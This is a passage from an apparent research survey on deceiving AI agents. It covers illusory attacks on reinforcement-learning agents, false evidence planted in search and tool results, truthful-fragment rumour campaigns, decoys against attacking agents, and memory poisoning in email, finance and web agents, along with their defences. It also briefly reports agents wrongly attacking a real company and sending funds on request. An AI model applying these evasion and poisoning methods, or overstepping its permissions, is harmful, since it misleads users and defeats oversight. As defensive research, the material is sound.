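At zero divergence, no detector that uses only these histories can work, because every history is equally probable with and without the attack. Any such detector raises an alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack. When the divergence ε is small but not zero, a standard inequality, which Zhang and colleagues also use, limits the gap between the two rates to √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02 and a false alarm rate of 3%, no such detector can catch more than 13% of attacked histories.

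Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task. The world starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. Suppose, for illustration, that the right action earns 2 in A and 1/2 in B, and a wrong action earns nothing.

| Attack | How often the victim sees A and B | Victim's average reward |
|---|---|---|
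| None | 1/3, 2/3 | 1 |
| Unconstrained: always reports the wrong state | 2/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| Illusory: reports every A as B, and half of the Bs as A | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/6 |

Without an attack, the victim averages 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. The unconstrained attacker makes every action wrong but reverses how often A and B are reported, a divergence of 0.23 nats, so a victim who plays repeatedly can notice. The illusory attacker keeps the frequencies the same by reporting every A as B and half of the Bs as A. The victim then acts correctly only when B is reported truthfully, which happens 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of the time, so it averages 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If it ignored the reports and always chose the action for A, it would average 2/3.

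Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim can't use its reward to detect the attack, either because it works out its own reward from its observations once it is in use, or because rewards come too rarely or too late to reveal much. Otherwise, it would soon notice the missing reward.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' perfect attack on CartPole uses the task's symmetry. The attacker reports the mirror image of the true starting position, so a pole leaning left appears to lean right. It then simulates how this imaginary pole would respond to the victim's actions and shows the victim the result. The victim balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls. A secret test signal in the commands would not expose the attack, because the imaginary pole responds to every command. Some tasks allow no perfect attack, so the researchers also trained attackers that are slightly detectable but do more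 damage.

### Benchmarks and human observers

An early version of the study compared three kinds of attack on four simulated tasks: CartPole, a pendulum, and two legged robots called HalfCheetah and Hopper. That version trained the illusory attacker with a penalty for reports that departed from the physics, instead of a direct limit on divergence. The detector learned to predict the next observation and raised an alarm if the prediction was too far off. Its false alarm rate was just over 3%. Each cell below gives the victim's reward, with the share of attacks detected in brackets. The attackers in the third and fourth columns had a budget of 0.2.

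| Task | No attack | State-adversarial attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (97.7%) | −1,170 (4.9%) | −1,205 (3.6%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (99.7%) | 9 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (97.1%) | −179 (4.7%) | 6 (3.3%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (95.6%) | −158 (3.5%) | 679 (3.2%) |

Avoiding detection reduced the damage by widely varying amounts. In CartPole, the trained illusory attack did as much damage as the state-adversarial one. In Hopper, the perfect attack left the victim with 71% of its normal reward.

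These simulators are deterministic, so any observation that breaks the physics stands out. Even at a budget of 0.05, the detector caught about 95% of the state-adversarial attacks. A real robot's noisy sensors would hide more of them. Franzmeyer and colleagues' 2024 conference version limits the divergence itself and uses a stronger detector, and its results are similar. But divergence over long histories is hard to calculate, so they estimated it and set ε for each task based on what the detector could detect. Those results show that one good detector failed, which is weaker than the proof for perfect attacks.

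Ten graduate students also watched short clips of CartPole and the pendulum and marked those in which the system seemed different from the one in an introductory video. They marked 81% of the clips with state-adversarial attacks, 32% of those with illusory attacks, and 34% of those with no attack. The students were not very reliable detectors, since they marked a third of the normal clips, and the CartPole clips lasted only 10 frames. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference between the illusory and normal clips.

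### How long detection takes

A defender can eventually detect an attack with nonzero divergence. Suppose each observation provides an average of 0.05 nats of evidence that an attack is under way, and the defender wants the history to be 100 times as probable under attack as without one. That takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, or about 4.6/0.05 = 92 observations. A sensor that reports ten times a second provides them in about nine seconds, which is long enough for a car to crash. If only one agent in a thousand is under attack, the odds after 92 observations are still about ten to one against an attack.

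The delivery robot from the first section gets one traffic report per trip, and an honest service reports "blocked" on 14% of trips. An attacker who always reports "blocked" passes the 100-to-1 mark on the third trip. If the attacker raises the share to only 26%, each report provides about 0.05 nats of evidence, so the robot needs about 92 trips to reach the same mark and makes around 11 needless detours along the way. These figures assume that the defender knows what the attack would look like, and a defender who has to guess will usually need longer.

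Franzmeyer and colleagues limit the KL divergence averaged over normal histories, but the evidence that builds up during an attack is the average over attacked histories, KL(ρ_ν ‖ ρ). The two are often close when small, but not if the attacker shows the agent something that could never happen normally. Showing it in one history out of 100 adds only about 0.01 nats to the divergence they limit, yet it exposes the attack in that history.

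A perfect attacker could keep the robot's "blocked" reports at exactly 14% by reporting "clear" whenever the road is blocked and "blocked" on some trips when it is clear. The average trip would then take 17.1 minutes, compared with 12.35 with an honest service. The robot could not detect this from the reports alone, but it could by timing its trips, because after a "clear" report it would get stuck about once in 9 trips instead of once in 172.

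Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a similar independent channel in CartPole by putting some of the sensors out of the attacker's reach. The channel helped only when it covered the pole and the agent had learned to use it. With truthful readings of the pole, an agent trained against an illusory attacker scored 182 out of 500, while an ordinary agent scored only about 10 because it had never learned to rely on those readings over the false ones. With truthful readings of the cart instead, the trained agent scored only 16.

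Work since 2024 has extended the problem, but detection still depends on outside information. Researchers have looked for better ways to train illusory attackers, which gets harder as histories get longer. They have also studied camouflage, in which the attacker makes unimportant objects look valuable so that a group of robots wastes effort on them. The zero-divergence result still holds because it follows from the definition of a detector. Even the consistency check is hard to apply to agents that read text, because no physical laws determine what text should come next on a web page.

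## False facts in the web pages and tools that language-model agents read, from 2023

By early 2023, companies had connected language models to search engines and other software, so strangers' text began to arrive in the same context as the user's request. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described how an attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in material the model retrieves, an attack called indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real products such as Microsoft's Bing Chat.

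For the next few years, researchers mostly thought of the threat as a hidden command. Two sets of tests from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, measure how often an agent follows instructions planted in its tool results. But a false statement, like the false road sign in the first section, can mislead even an agent that ignores every planted command.

### From commands to evidence

Many systems search a collection of documents for passages related to a question and put the best matches into the model's context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add to the collection can plant a false passage. The passage has to match the question well enough for the search to return it and be convincing enough for the model to repeat the falsehood. It needs no instructions, because the false facts lead the model to the attacker's conclusion. PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues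 presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is an attack of this kind, and later studies have used its method.

In late March 2026, according to Claw Times, Matija Franklin and four colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *AI Agent Traps*, which classifies malicious web content by the part of the agent it targets. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* lists the targets as perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics between several agents, and the human supervisor. A false passage that misleads an agent's reasoning during one task may do no harm afterwards, but one stored in its memory can mislead it again weeks later. Franklin wrote that researchers have demonstrated every type of trap, though a demonstration doesn't measure how often an attack works.

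### A proxy that alters search results

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, measured how often false evidence misleads agents. Their test system, POTEMKIN, is a proxy that alters the results an agent's tools return but leaves the agent's instructions, model and task unchanged. The researchers ran more than 11,000 tasks on five agents, all built on models from 2024, and allowed each agent ten tool calls per task. Gemini models wrote the false material so that no agent would be judging text in its own style.

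In the first experiment, the agents searched for evidence on claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with known verdicts, and judged whether each claim was true. Each search returned ten passages, of which one, three or five were false. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases in which the agent declined to answer.

| Agent | No attack | 1 false passage in 10 | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
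|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 37.3 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4 | 33.3 | 58.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 66.2 |
| Overall | 7.9 | 40.2 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

A single false passage among ten made the agents wrong five times as often. Increasing the number of false passages from three to five made little difference on average, although DeepSeek-V3 got much worse and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got slightly better.

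One false claim was that New Zealand's Abortion Legislation Act of 2020 allows "controversial abortion methods". According to the planted passage, the act took abortion out of the criminal code and "does not prohibit particular procedures". GPT-4o judged the claim true with high confidence and gave the passage's statements as its reasons. If the genuine passages don't mention particular procedures, they don't contradict the planted one, which may be why one planted passage was often enough to mislead the model.

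The researchers also varied the style of the false passages. Those written like neutral news-agency reports led to wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for an academic style full of citations and 36.9% for vague, hedged rumour. Zhan and colleagues think models have learned to discount overtly persuasive text, though they did not test this explanation. Many true reports use the same neutral style, so a filter for suspicious wording would probably be worst at catching the most effective passages.

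Another test paired claims that differed only in how confidently they were worded, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with hedged wording and 6.8% of those with confident wording. Wording made little difference for false claims. The researchers warn that an attacker could suppress a true finding by rewriting it more cautiously. The evidence is thin, because Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3 account for the whole effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference, and Qwen2.5 did slightly better with hedged claims. The percentages are consistent with about 15 true claims per agent for each wording, which would mean ten mistakes in total on hedged claims and five on confident ones.

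### Invented papers that cite one another

In the second experiment, the agents reviewed the research literature on a topic, using tools that looked up papers and their references. The collection held 9,878 real papers, and the proxy added invented ones. The references in each invented paper led to other invented papers and, after two, three or five steps, back to the first.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 opened an invented paper in about 95% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25% and Llama-3 in 6%. After opening one, every agent except Llama-3 spent between 43% and 73% of its lookups on invented papers. The length of the loop made almost no difference.

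Agents returned to the invented papers more than once in only 0.9% of runs, though Zhan and colleagues describe the danger as agents collapsing into infinite loops. In 27% of runs the agent used the papers without going round the loop, and in about 31% it went round once before its budget ran out. More often, agents produced literature reviews that cited papers that do not exist. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both presented an invented survey as a key work, and Qwen2.5 repeated its invented count of 450 citations. An agent that recommends an invented survey falsely believes that the survey exists, even though the researchers say this trap works whatever the agent believes.

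Llama-3's low figure doesn't show resistance, because the model had few chances to be deceived. It opened a paper and then looked up its references in only 8 of 450 runs, and in 7 of those it opened an invented paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate also doubles, to 51%, when only runs with both steps are counted. Looking things up less often reduces an agent's exposure to false facts, but it also limits what the agent learns from its tools.

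The researchers conclude that resistance to false passages and resistance to false references are independent. They trained a statistical model on each experiment to predict which attacks would succeed, then tested it on the other. Each model's score was the probability that it would rank a random successful attack above a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.55 and 0.58, so the features that predicted success in one experiment were of little use for predicting it in the other.

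That result concerns the features of individual runs. A comparison of whole agents does not support the paper's further claim that resistance to one attack "often increases vulnerability to the other". Among the agents other than Llama-3, which hardly used the tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against both attacks and Qwen2.5 did worst. The results do show that an agent that does well against false passages can still do badly against false references. When the researchers repeated the tests on five newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of wrong verdicts, 26.3% with half the passages false, but still opened invented papers in 58% of runs.

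The newer models, which also included GPT-5.2, gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, down from 58.4% for the 2024 models. They opened invented papers in 72.7% of runs, the same as the average for the four older agents that used the tools properly, but wasted less of their budget on those papers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

The agents in these tests had no independent channel, so the results do not show how an agent would do if it could compare several sources. The researchers tried two simple defences separately, one that discarded text a language model found improbable and one that told the agent to scrutinise what its tools returned. The first cut the success rate of false passages from 41% to 22%, and the second cut it to 14%. Both stopped the false references entirely, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 83% to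 48% with the first defence and 54% with the second. The wary delivery robot also performed worse when it discounted true traffic reports along with false ones.

### True fragments arranged into a false story

An attacker can also mislead an agent using only true statements, by choosing which ones it sees. Suppose drivers on the delivery robot's main road post reports, and 80% of them mention slow traffic when the road is blocked, compared with 20% when it is clear. The robot reads three reports, all of slow traffic. If it assumes they are a random sample, each one multiplies the odds of a blockage by four, and together they raise its estimated probability of a blockage from 0.1 to 0.88. But that assumption is false if an attacker picked the three out of 20 reports because they mentioned slow traffic. Even on a clear road, at least three reports in 20 would mention slow traffic about 79%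 of the time, so a robot that knew about the selection should raise its estimate only to 0.12.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, automated this kind of attack for social media, adding careful wording and ordering to the selection. Their system, Generative Montage, takes its name from film editing, in which viewers connect shots that have nothing to do with each other. It gives a language model three roles:

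- The Writer drafts an account from true posts that favours a chosen rumour. It may be ambiguous or general, but it may not invent anything.
- The Editor cuts the draft into short posts and orders them so that a reader will see a connection.
- The Director estimates how strongly the result would persuade the victim and asks for revisions. It also rejects anything false.

Fake accounts then publish the posts among ordinary ones.

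One rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first person killed in the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed Merabet at the scene as the attack began and later reported his death. Neither fact shows who died first, but the victim model inferred that he did, with a stated confidence of 0.92. In another case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model inferred that there were 13 hostages.

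The researchers tested 14 models on rumours from six news events, with five separate runs for each rumour. On average, the proprietary models accepted the rumour in 74.4% of runs and the models with downloadable weights in 70.6%. The rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

These rates need some care because some of the rumours were unverified rather than false. A model that accepted a rumour had therefore gone beyond its evidence but was not necessarily wrong. Some posts also came close to stating the rumour. For example, in a case about whether the gunman in an Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, the Writer's draft mentioned reports of a conversion.

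The arrangement of the material affected the success rate. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full system succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% without the Editor, 63.5% without the Director's revisions, and 26.8% for a single model working from one prompt. Success was highest with 11 to 15 posts, since a smaller set did not suggest a story and a larger one introduced contradictions.

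Hu and colleagues also report that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable, which held for some small open models. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model accepted the rumour in 79.2% of runs, compared with 67.1% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Asking either model to reason step by step raised its rate by a few points on the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours. But among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 85.5% for GPT-4.1-nano to 72.7% for the larger GPT-4.1-mini and 65.9% for the full GPT-4.1.

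Asking several models did not solve the problem. In a November follow-up, Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, report that a majority vote of five victim models still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate model that read both the posts and the victims' reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. All five victims had read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent confirmation of a rumour.

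The follow-up also looked for signs that could expose the attack. The researchers measured how far each post, shown on its own, moved a model towards the rumour. Deleting the most influential post from the full set changed the model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% when a different post was deleted at random. However, well-supported stories also contain influential posts. In invented worlds where the researchers knew all the facts, an alarm based on how unevenly the posts influenced the model would have wrongly flagged 81% to 100% of the stories whose conclusions were properly supported.

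They therefore built a monitor that instead checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. It raises an alarm when the posts strongly promote a claim but none establishes it. It flagged 91.1% of the attacks and only 4.4% of ordinary sets of posts about the same events. The ordinary posts were easy to tell apart because they hardly promoted the claim. When the researchers used Generative Montage to promote claims that were not rumours, only 38.8% of the sets contained a post that established the claim. The monitor also cannot recognise a sound conclusion that depends on two posts together. Even so, telling four models what the monitor had found made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

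*VisualMontage* (2026) extends the attack to sequences of authentic images, with captions that describe only what is visible.

Models can make the same kind of mistake without an attacker. Hu and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported, where a Claude agent took part in a security exercise against a fictional company. The agent decided that a real company was part of the exercise because the names were similar and the exercise network could reach the real company's systems. Both observations were true, but neither showed that the agent had permission to attack the company.

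### False leads for attacking agents

An agent that breaks into computer systems also plans from what it reads, so defenders can mislead it with false premises. Security teams have long planted decoys, such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder uses them. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, has tested how well they work against AI agents.

Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that Tracebit, in experiments published in July 2026, planted text on sensitive topics to make attacking models refuse to continue. References to dangerous biology stopped Western models, and politically sensitive subjects stopped Chinese ones. Tracebit called these strings context bombs. They did not depend on false beliefs, but the company later extended the name to false documents and other traps that influence what an agent does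 next.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, from October 2026, tested nine of these techniques on seven models, separately and together. The agents started with limited access to a simulated company's cloud systems and had two hours to reach objectives such as stealing data or gaining more privileges. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the techniques cut the success of attacks by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. The effect varied a lot between models and techniques.

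The clearest deception was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Some agents believed it and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. They still aimed to break in, and avoiding decoys was sensible, but they were wrong about which targets were real. With this report alone, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in fewer of their runs, but OpenAI's Astra reached objectives sooner than it did without the report. Tracebit does not say why, but a report that lists real targets can help an agent that doubts the warnings.

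Other techniques delayed agents without necessarily deceiving them. One made them crack several layers of real encryption, and another slowed the service they were using. A third offered an endless supply of pages that repeated the same six fragments of data. The model GLM wasted time going through 825 pages, even though it correctly recognised that the supply was effectively endless. With all nine techniques in place, Astra took nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives. GPT-5.6 Cyber and three of the Chinese models were affected more, while GLM and Anthropic's Opus, like Astra, still reached objectives in some runs.

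Delays are likely to last longer as a defence than false reports, because a delay gives defenders time to respond even if the agent understands what is happening, whereas a false report stops working once the agent disbelieves it. Two of the measures can also be misleading. The average time to a first objective covers only the runs that reached one, so it can fall when the slower runs fail. The cost per objective includes failed runs, so it rises when agents fail more often, even if each run costs the same.

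Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results, because it uses the same experiments to decide which techniques to build into its product. It describes a careful method, with an untouched copy of the environment for each run and a comparison in which the same model has the same time but no new deception. It also admits that agents sometimes recognised the fake environment or completed attacks that its scoring software missed. But it runs each technique only ten times per model, which is too few to measure small differences. Chee (2026), in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, reports that two other security companies, Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, also found that AI models often fall for decoys.

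An attacking agent may learn to check a suspected decoy before using it. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026), an economic analysis of fake passwords, shows that checking is most attractive to an intruder who is only just willing to use the password. The delivery robot would face the same choice if it could find out for certain whether the main road is blocked before choosing a route. If it puts the probability of a blockage at 0.3, where the two routes are equally good, knowing would save it 10.5 minutes on average. At 0.68, its belief after the false report in the first section, knowing would save only 4.8 minutes, because the detour would usually be the right choice anyway. A deceiver who barely tips the decision therefore gives the victim the strongest reason to check. Gans also finds that making checking easier can lead intruders to set off fewer decoys without attacking fewer real targets,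 so a fall in alarms does not prove that the real passwords are safer.

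## False memories that last between sessions, from 2024

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers give agents a memory, which is a store of text outside the model. The agent adds notes to it while working and searches it when a new task begins. The notes can include a client's address or a method that worked last month, but also a falsehood that a stranger planted. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption and saves as fact a claim in its hidden text that a particular company is the official provider of emergency bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company.

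An agent reading a false web page can at least see where the claim comes from. Once stored, a claim can return in unrelated tasks, usually without its provenance (a record of where information came from and who could have altered it). Suppose the delivery robot saves the note "main road blocked" and then learns of a 30% chance that an attacker controls the traffic service. If the note lists the service as its source, the robot can cut its belief in the blockage from 0.68 to 0.24, as in the first section. If the note lists no source, the robot can't tell that it needs correcting, and might even mistake its own note for a second report of the blockage.

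### From an email to an action

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked office assistants that handle email and calendars. In one attack, an email says that a colleague has a new address. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. This is a premise attack because the email doesn't need to contain an instruction. The attack succeeds only if the false address passes through four steps: writing, storage, retrieval and use.

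Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways text gets written to an agent's memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction, in something it reads, to remember a statement, or the developer may have instructed it to save anything useful. It may also summarise its context when a session ends or the context gets too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it and make it look worth keeping. Repeating a claim helps when the agent summarises, because the agent treats repetition as a sign of importance.

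The attack then depends on the memory system storing the falsehood. Some systems keep the full text, while others extract facts or merge new notes with old ones. About 98% of Torres and colleagues' attacks left their falsehood in memory. All the failures were in two systems, Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite what they receive.

At the start of a task, the agent retrieves the few memories that best match the request, often by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask and write something similar. In Torres and colleagues' attack, the attacker cannot see the memory or the user's requests, but can learn how people usually phrase such requests from a public collection of office emails.

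Finally, the agent has to act on the memory without checking it. The assistants did so about 60% of the time on average. ExpeL did so least often, at 28% to 63% depending on the model, because it treats memories as examples of past attempts rather than established facts.

Dash and colleagues describe an attacker who plants false experience, an invented record of a successful task that the agent then imitates. Some agents also refine their own procedures and count every run without an error as a success, so a harmful step becomes more entrenched each time the agent uses the procedure.

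### AgentPoison and MINJA

Early attacks on agent memory required more access than later ones. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues put poisoned records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base. They used an optimisation algorithm to find a trigger phrase that moves the embedding of any request containing it into a small, separate region, where the search finds the poisoned records. The attack outperformed four other methods on three agents, but it requires write access to the store and a request that contains the trigger.

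*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that needs no write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. In one version, the attacker asks about a hospital patient and adds a note claiming that the patient's data has moved to another patient's number. The agent reasons as if the note were true and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter notes, until the stored record looks like a normal question with a plausible answer. Dong and colleagues reported that over 95% of their false records got into memory and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets.

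These results came from nearly empty memories. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about patient records. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When it started with six genuine records, two of them about the patient concerned, the rates fell to about 7% and zero.

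The agent retrieved the three stored questions whose spelling was closest to the new one. The false records contained two patient numbers and the new question only one, so genuine records about the same patient were a closer match. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose again to 38% and 27%. The experiment used only one pair of patients and one question. The protection came largely from having genuine records about the right patient, so a large memory with nothing about that patient might offer little protection.

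Sunil and colleagues also tried a defence that gave each new memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate memories, including the harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each the highest possible score, although 54 of them were malicious.

### Invented conversations in a financial agent

ElizaOS is a framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that agents built with it together managed more than $25 million. The researchers first posted a reply on X asking one of these agents to send them a small sum, and it sent real money. Marking outside text as untrusted data stopped this attack.

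They then attacked the agent through its memory. On the chat service Discord, they sent it a message that contained an invented conversation, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, and ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. ElizaOS keeps one memory for all users and platforms, so when someone on X later asked for a transfer, the agent retrieved the invented conversation and sent the money (test currency this time) to the attacker's address. The planted text still contained instructions, so this was partly an injected command, but it also relied on the false premise that the conversation had taken place.

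To compare the two routes, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks such as transferring tokens, placing trades and voting on proposals. They put the same malicious text either in a tool's result, as in ordinary prompt injection, or in the agent's memory. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models, prompt injection almost never worked, but the memory attack succeeded 55.1% of the time.

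Warning the models about harmful instructions, or telling them to ask the user before any transaction, greatly reduced prompt injection. These defenses gave some protection against blunt false memories but little against persuasive ones. One false memory recorded a vote as already approved and needing no confirmation, so the model had no reason to ask.

The benchmark puts the false memory directly into the model's context, so it skips three of the four steps. The 55.1% is therefore the success rate after an attacker has already got a falsehood written, stored and retrieved.

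Training protected the model from false memories better than warnings did. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 2,200 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. The attack's success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed 85.1% of its tasks under attack, up from 44.6%. The test used only single-step tasks and attacks of the same general kind as those in training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle longer tasks or unfamiliar attacks.

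### Extra steps in a web agent's plan

Agent-E, a web-browsing agent, seems harder to attack this way because it discards its plan at the end of each session. One component writes the plan and another carries it out in the browser. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) added steps to the stored plan while the agent was working. The attacker needs write access to the plan, perhaps through a malicious browser extension or an insecure cloud service. This is a borderline premise attack because the attacker changes the plan directly. The agent's false belief is that it wrote the added steps itself.

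When the added step was related to the user's task, Agent-E gave the attacker's chosen opinion in 94.7% of runs, promoted a product in 78.7%, and stated a chosen falsehood in 18.7%. When the step was unrelated, the agent still gave the chosen opinion in 70.7% of runs but never stated the chosen falsehood. The agent was browsing the web, where search results could contradict a false fact but could hardly settle which technology product is the most influential.

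The researchers tried to steal personal data by linking the user's task to that goal through plausible intermediate steps. A recipe search led to nearby restaurants serving the dish, then to the user's address, and then to the attacker's website. These linked steps worked in 53.3% of runs, compared with 35.6% for steps that were only related to the task and none for unrelated steps.

On a separate set of 45 browsing tasks, a security warning and markers around outside text stopped most prompt injections, but a single corrupted plan still made Agent-E leak data 46% of the time. Browser-use, a simpler agent without a separate planner, leaked data 63% of the time when the attack altered its stored history.

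### Attacks on a memory already in use

In the most thorough test on a recent model, the attacks got much weaker as the agent accumulated genuine memories. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems through long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted one malicious text in one tool result and counted how many later tasks it affected. The text was an instruction, so the results are more about stored commands than false facts, but both have to pass through the same four steps.

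The first three columns of figures below are for attacks that a language model had improved through practice runs, against agents that started with an empty memory. The last two are for agents that had already stored an average of 48 ordinary conversations. All figures are percentages.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the text | Share of those in which the agent acted on it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, with history | Runs affected at least once, with history |
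|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 5.3 | 45.2 |

The third column of figures is the product of the first two. A-MEM retrieved the text in 93.4% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 47.1% of those, so the attack affected 44.0% of later tasks. Graphiti stored the text almost every time but rarely retrieved it, because its searches return short facts about how things are related instead of the original text.

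The runs with history also mixed all four kinds of task, and mixing alone weakened the attack. But every system retrieved the text less often in these runs than in mixed runs without the earlier conversations. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%. A low rate per task can still affect many runs, because a run had about 21 later tasks on average. With Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks but 45.2% of runs.

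Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that acts on it may record what it did and so create another copy in its own words. In the improved attacks on A-MEM, about 63% of the retrievals included text written or rewritten in later sessions. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories make an instruction look established.

Torres and colleagues' 60% is much higher than the rates with history, but their assistant's memory held only five days of events, and they asked it the very question the false memory was written for. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, whether or not it suited the attack. An attacker who knows what the user will ask is therefore much more dangerous than these averages suggest. In *MemPoison* (2026), Gao, Xia and colleagues also report high rates, with poisoned memories pushing ten undefended agents towards the attacker's answer in 55% to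 67% of cases.

### Filters that miss polite falsehoods

Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two styles, one with direct instructions and one with false facts or polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect prompt injection, caught no attacks in either style. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the attacks in the first style but only 6% of those in the second.

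The researchers' own defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels, each of which uses a language model to judge what the agent may store. The middle level gives each memory a vulnerability score:

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

An instruction has a type value of 1, contact information 0.1, and a fact 0. An untrusted email has an origin value of 0.2. The score is the type value multiplied by one minus the origin value, and the agent rejects anything that scores 0.6 or more. An instruction in an untrusted email scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the agent doesn't store it. A false new address for a colleague scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and passes, and a false fact scores zero whoever sent it. A separate usefulness test could still reject them, but an attacker will try to make a falsehood look useful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this level still let through 70% to 84% of the attacks.

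The strictest level checks explicitly whether a memory could redirect messages or leak information. With three of the four models, it let an average of 15% of the attacks into memory, and a second check on each retrieved memory brought their overall success rate below 12%. Llama 3.1 8B handled the strict format poorly and admitted 77% of the attacks, but the second check reduced the overall success rate to 20%. The assistants became only slightly less useful. None of the attackers knew about the defence, so these rates could rise once they adapt to it.

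An attacker might not need to store anything false. *MemForm* (2026) considers attackers who influence which experiences an agent learns from and in what order. The agent could then draw the wrong lesson from accurate memories, just as true posts suggested a false story in the previous section.

### Believing that a person is not real

A false memory can also weaken a model's protective behaviour when that behaviour depends on a belief. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested this with a standard experiment from social psychology. They split 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had each agent divide points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options. In one version of the task, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while option 3 gave 16 to the recipient from the agent's own group and 8 to the one from the other group.

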